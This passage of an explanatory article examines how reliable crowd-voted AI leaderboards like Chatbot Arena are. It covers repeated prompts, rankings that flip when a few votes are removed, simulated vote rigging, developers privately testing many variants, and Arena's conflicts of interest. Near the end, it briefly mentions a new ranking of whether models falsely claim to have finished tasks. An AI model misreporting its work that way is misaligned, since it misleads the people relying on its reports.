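The alternative is to predict each person's taste, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *DesignPref*, Peng and colleagues report that a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer better than a model trained on 20 times as many choices from the whole group. The follow-up found a much smaller benefit from a few answers. Its method got 61.1% right when it predicted a new person's choices from those of the other 19, and 62.0% after eight answers from that person. Siding with the majority would get about 69.5% right, so there is still more to gain from predicting what people have in common.

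Peng and colleagues also tried the method on 12 new users. For each request, a model generated 16 screens using the user's own written description of their taste. The method and a general AI model that had read the same description each picked one of the 16. The method's picks won 60.4% of their comparisons against all the alternatives, compared with 50.9% for the general model's picks. The study didn't test a version that used only the shared preferences of earlier participants, without the eight answers. The method's advantage may therefore come mostly from knowing what people generally like, which an arena's average also measures.

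## How far does the ranking depend on which votes and model versions are counted?

An arena ranking can keep its broad order after the operator removes 40% of the votes, yet two particular votes can decide which model comes first. Developers also affect the ranking when they test many versions of a model privately and publish only one.

### Repeated prompts

WebDev Arena's front page offered sample prompts for visitors to use instead of writing their own. Arena found that a large share of the votes came from these prompts, so its team removed the repeated prompts and recalculated the ranking. This cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, and only a few models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, swapped places.

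The sample prompts therefore did not produce the order. But the check is weaker than it looks, because every vote in the second ranking was also counted in the first, so the two were bound to be similar. A stricter test would rank the models once on the repeated prompts alone and once on the rest.

Removing some votes can also change the gap between two models without changing their order. Suppose model A leads model B by 80 points on prompts that visitors wrote themselves and is level with it on the sample prompts. If 40% of the votes come from sample prompts, A leads by 47 points overall, and removing those votes raises its lead to 80.

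The prompts left after removing repeats may still not resemble what people want from a web developer. Website design made up 15.3% of WebDev Arena's requests, games 12.1% and copies of existing sites 11.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the worst models at games but did much better on other types of request, so a different mix of requests would have changed its place in the ranking.

Text prompts also repeat. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined 197,217 one-message conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to models made by Cohere, an AI company where most of the team work. About 20% were repeats of other prompts, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025. A developer who has one month's prompts has therefore already seen a small part of the next month's test. 新智元's *年入1亿美元！两个90后伯克利室友，搞出最赚钱的AI生意* (2026), a Chinese news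 report, puts the share of new prompts at about 80% a day, so the share of repeats seems to have stayed about the same.

### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. They estimated how much each vote widens the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes that widen it most, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. The refitting confirmed every change they report, but the search may have missed even smaller sets.

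| Data | Votes | Votes removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 prepared questions, expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, one preview version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results move the scores more than expected ones, so these two losses were enough to keep it just behind another GPT-4 preview.

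Removing a few chosen votes can change which model ranks first because the top models are nearly tied. Suppose A beats B in 510 of 1,000 battles. A leads by 7 rating points, far less than the 22-point margin of error. Removing 21 of A's wins puts B ahead, 490 to 489. Removing 21 votes at random would almost never do this, because some would be wins for A and some for B. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, and the first-placed model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the first-placed model stayed first in all 100.

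Margins of error don't remove the problem entirely. Using Arena's method of ranking by whether the margins overlap, Huang and colleagues changed the set of models in first place by removing 29 votes on Chatbot Arena and 160 on WebDev Arena, which had had a single clear leader. But removing 160 votes that all favour one side is a severe test that doesn't resemble deliberate data cleaning.

The result matters most when an operator decides which votes to discard. A rule that excludes quick votes or unusual voters can remove thousands of votes. If it removes slightly more of the leading model's wins than its rival's, it can reverse a lead that depends on 18 votes.

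MT-bench was the only language model test Huang and colleagues checked whose ranking held up when 1% of the votes were removed. They credit its expert judges and carefully written questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its ranking may be more stable because the gaps between neighbouring models are wider.

### Organised and automated voting

People who want a model to rise in the ranking could also add votes. Researchers have estimated how many they would need by adding simulated votes to old voting records.

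*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers at Google and several universities with help from Chatbot Arena's developers, used 1.7 million recorded votes to estimate how many dishonest votes would change a model's rank. The researchers assumed that a dishonest voter could recognise the target model's answers 95% of the time, which they had found to be feasible. Moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and fewer than 1,000 in six of the eight cases. Because the target model appears in only a small share of battles, the voter would have to start between 10,000 and 196,000 of them, which is easier to notice than the votes themselves.

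*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) likewise reports that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank in a dataset of about the same size. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller dataset of just over 100,000 votes and found that adding fewer than 2,000 could move many models by two or three places. With 10,000 added votes, some models rose by as many as 20 places.

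The number of votes needed to change a model's rank depends heavily on how closely the models are bunched, because a model just below a cluster can pass several rivals with a small gain. It also grows roughly in proportion to the total votes on the leaderboard, according to Fleisig and colleagues. A change that takes 2,000 votes on a leaderboard of 100,000 would take about 100,000 on one of 5 million, the size they give for Arena's text leaderboard. Leaderboards for code and search are much smaller, so they are easier to influence.

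The main defences make dishonest voting harder. An operator can require a login, limit how much each account can do, use tests that separate people from bots, and compare each person's votes with the usual pattern. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on use, and was adding logins and another bot test when the study done with its developers was published. None of this stops a group with enough money to pay many people to vote. Requiring a login may also change who takes part.

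At the time, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, and Fleisig and colleagues did not try their methods on a live leaderboard. It is therefore unknown how well the current defences work against a determined group.

If many people ask questions in one language or on one subject, models that are good at it rise in the ranking, even if everyone votes sincerely. Checks on voters also miss this effect, which moved models by up to 15 places in simulations. An operator can reduce it by giving each group of prompts equal weight, but has to decide what the groups are.

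The ranking also depends on which models are included. In the real votes, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the most battles, raised six other models by one to three places. Fleisig and colleagues propose a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models, which makes it harder to change the ranking by adding competitors. With this formula, the largest gain from adding competitors fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

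### Private testing before a release

In the most detailed criticism of Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues concluded that its rules favoured a few large companies. They based this on combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

The team disclosed that Cohere's own models compete on the leaderboard and that the project began after the company noticed one of them was getting few battles. Willison highlighted the disclosure on his blog and called the result "quite a salty paper". Besides Cohere staff, the team included researchers from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions.

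To find unreleased models, Singh and colleagues collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Adding the leaderboard for image questions brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. The method is approximate because models can misidentify themselves. The period also led up to Meta's launch, so the counts may be too low for companies that were between releases.

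Developers did not have to publish the results of these tests. A company could enter many variants, see how each one scored and release the best.

LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

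### Why the best of ten scores too high

Publishing only the best of several results inflates a score even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten variants, each with a true score of 1500. After about 1,200 votes each, their measured scores have a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the developer publishes a score about 15 points too high.

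In general,

average excess = c × standard error

where c depends only on the number of variants.

| Variants tested | c | Average excess with a standard error of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

Fifteen points would have lifted the tenth-placed model on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 to third.

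LMArena replied that the excess soon disappears because the chosen model keeps collecting new votes, which played no part in the selection. If the published variant collects another 2,000 votes and the operator pools them with the first 1,200, the excess does fall, from 15 points to about 6, and after 10,000 new votes it is below 2. The excess is largest when the model first appears on the leaderboard.

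The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives 14 if each variant has 3,000 votes, so the estimate is plausible. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary elsewhere in their paper gives about 100 points from ten. LMArena objected that these figures follow from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. The objection is right, because a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires the variants' measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and 100 points from ten requires about 65.

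Real variants do differ, however, so most of the gain from choosing among them can be genuine. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of the ten is on average 34 points above the middle. True differences account for four-fifths of the variance, so about 27 of those points are a real advantage with voters. The other 7 are luck, which new votes would remove.

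LMArena considers the 27 points a success because it thinks a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see them partly as an advantage in suiting one arena's voters, which a developer who enters only one variant can't gain. The calculation can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show whether the variant that voters like best is also the best for other users.

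### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organisers. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are not evidence that the arena measures badly. With margins of about 21 points, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this ordinary error, while a developer with one entry is as likely to be hurt by it as helped.

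The team also compared two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point difference is slightly more than its margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

### Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. According to a news article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. The version on the arena had been "optimized for conversationality" and was not the one available to users.

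More votes would not have corrected this, since they would only have produced a more precise score for the wrong model. LMArena wrote in its reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which seems inconsistent with Maverick's entry. It acknowledged helping Meta with tests before the release, as it had helped many other developers.

### Unequal shares of the data

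Battles give developers data as well as a ranking. A company that runs its own model can record every prompt Chatbot Arena sends to it. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%.

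Some companies received more prompts than others partly because they had more models in the arena. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one model to three. The arena's software also picked some models for battles more often. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller company.

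LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and that the critics had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The dispute is largely about categories, since the critics' separate figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

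### What a developer gains from arena data

Singh and colleagues measured the value of arena data by training three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
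|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain reported in the paper's abstract. If that gain carried over to the arena, it would raise a model's score by about 200 points. The models did no better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Singh and colleagues conclude that the training adapted the models to the arena without making them more capable in general.

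LMArena objected that the experiment shows nothing about human votes because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge. This is a fair objection to the 112% figure. GPT-4o may also favor a style that models learn from arena data, and one multiple-choice test is a narrow measure of general ability. The RSI Arena experiment, which did use human voters, supports the direction of the claim, but its median gain of 28 points suggests a much smaller effect.

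### Models that stop appearing

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the arena's published code listed only 47 as retired. A developer could not easily find out that its model had been dropped. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open ones, a modest difference.

A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts. The Bradley–Terry model can compare it with newer models through shared opponents, but the comparison can be unfair if the mix of prompts has changed. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was good at Russian but retired before the increase, its score doesn't reflect the change.

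Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of four models on two kinds of task and found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often. LMArena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones.

### What Arena changed and what remains disputed

LMArena accepted some of the criticism. Besides the clearer rules on testing and retirement, it promised to label a new model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants at the same time. The label would stay until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release.

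This rule only partly addresses the selection effect. A developer who tests exactly ten variants gets no label, but with 2,000 votes each, the top scorer among ten equally strong variants would be rated about 12 points too high. If Arena pools the old votes with 2,000 new ones, about 6 of those points would remain by the time it would remove a label. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the excess.

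LMArena did not accept the two strictest proposals, which were to publish the score of every variant tested and to limit each developer to perhaps three at a time. Private testing continued, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the arena under the code name "summit" before its release. However, LMArena's ranking formula now corrects for uneven sampling.

The size of the selection effect on real leaderboards remains disputed. Settling the dispute would require the scores of variants that developers tested without releasing, but Arena's published datasets leave out private battles. The two sides also disagree about whether smaller developers knew they could test as many variants as Meta did, and about how much training on arena data helps a model win human votes.

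The argument continued after their exchange. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The abstract of that version keeps the paper's central claims but attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" instead of naming Meta. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues still described the extent of the problems as debated.

### A referee paid by the players

Since these disputes began, Arena has become a large business whose customers include the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives model developers and other companies analyses of how Arena users respond to their models. Arena's annual revenue, projected from current sales, rose from $30 million around the end of 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Constantin reports that customers pay for what they use, so this income depends on developers continuing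 to order tests.

Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). It said in its announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on this role (quoted in Chinese in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). At the same time, it introduced a ranking of how well models behave, for example whether they claim to have finished tasks they haven't.

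Models still enter the public leaderboard for free when released, and no published evidence shows that a payment has raised a score. Arena also has a strong reason to stay honest, because developers would gain little from a ranking that people believed could be bought.

Arena's conflict of interest lies in small decisions about which votes to discard, how to count ties, whether to turn style control on by default, how often to show each model and when to stop treating a score as provisional. Each choice can move a model by a few points, and on the text leaderboard in November 2026, only 11 points separated ranks three to ten. Paying customers also learn more about what voters like than other developers do, which adds to the unequal access that Singh and colleagues criticised in 2025. Arena publishes its ranking code, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without all the votes, including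 those from private tests.
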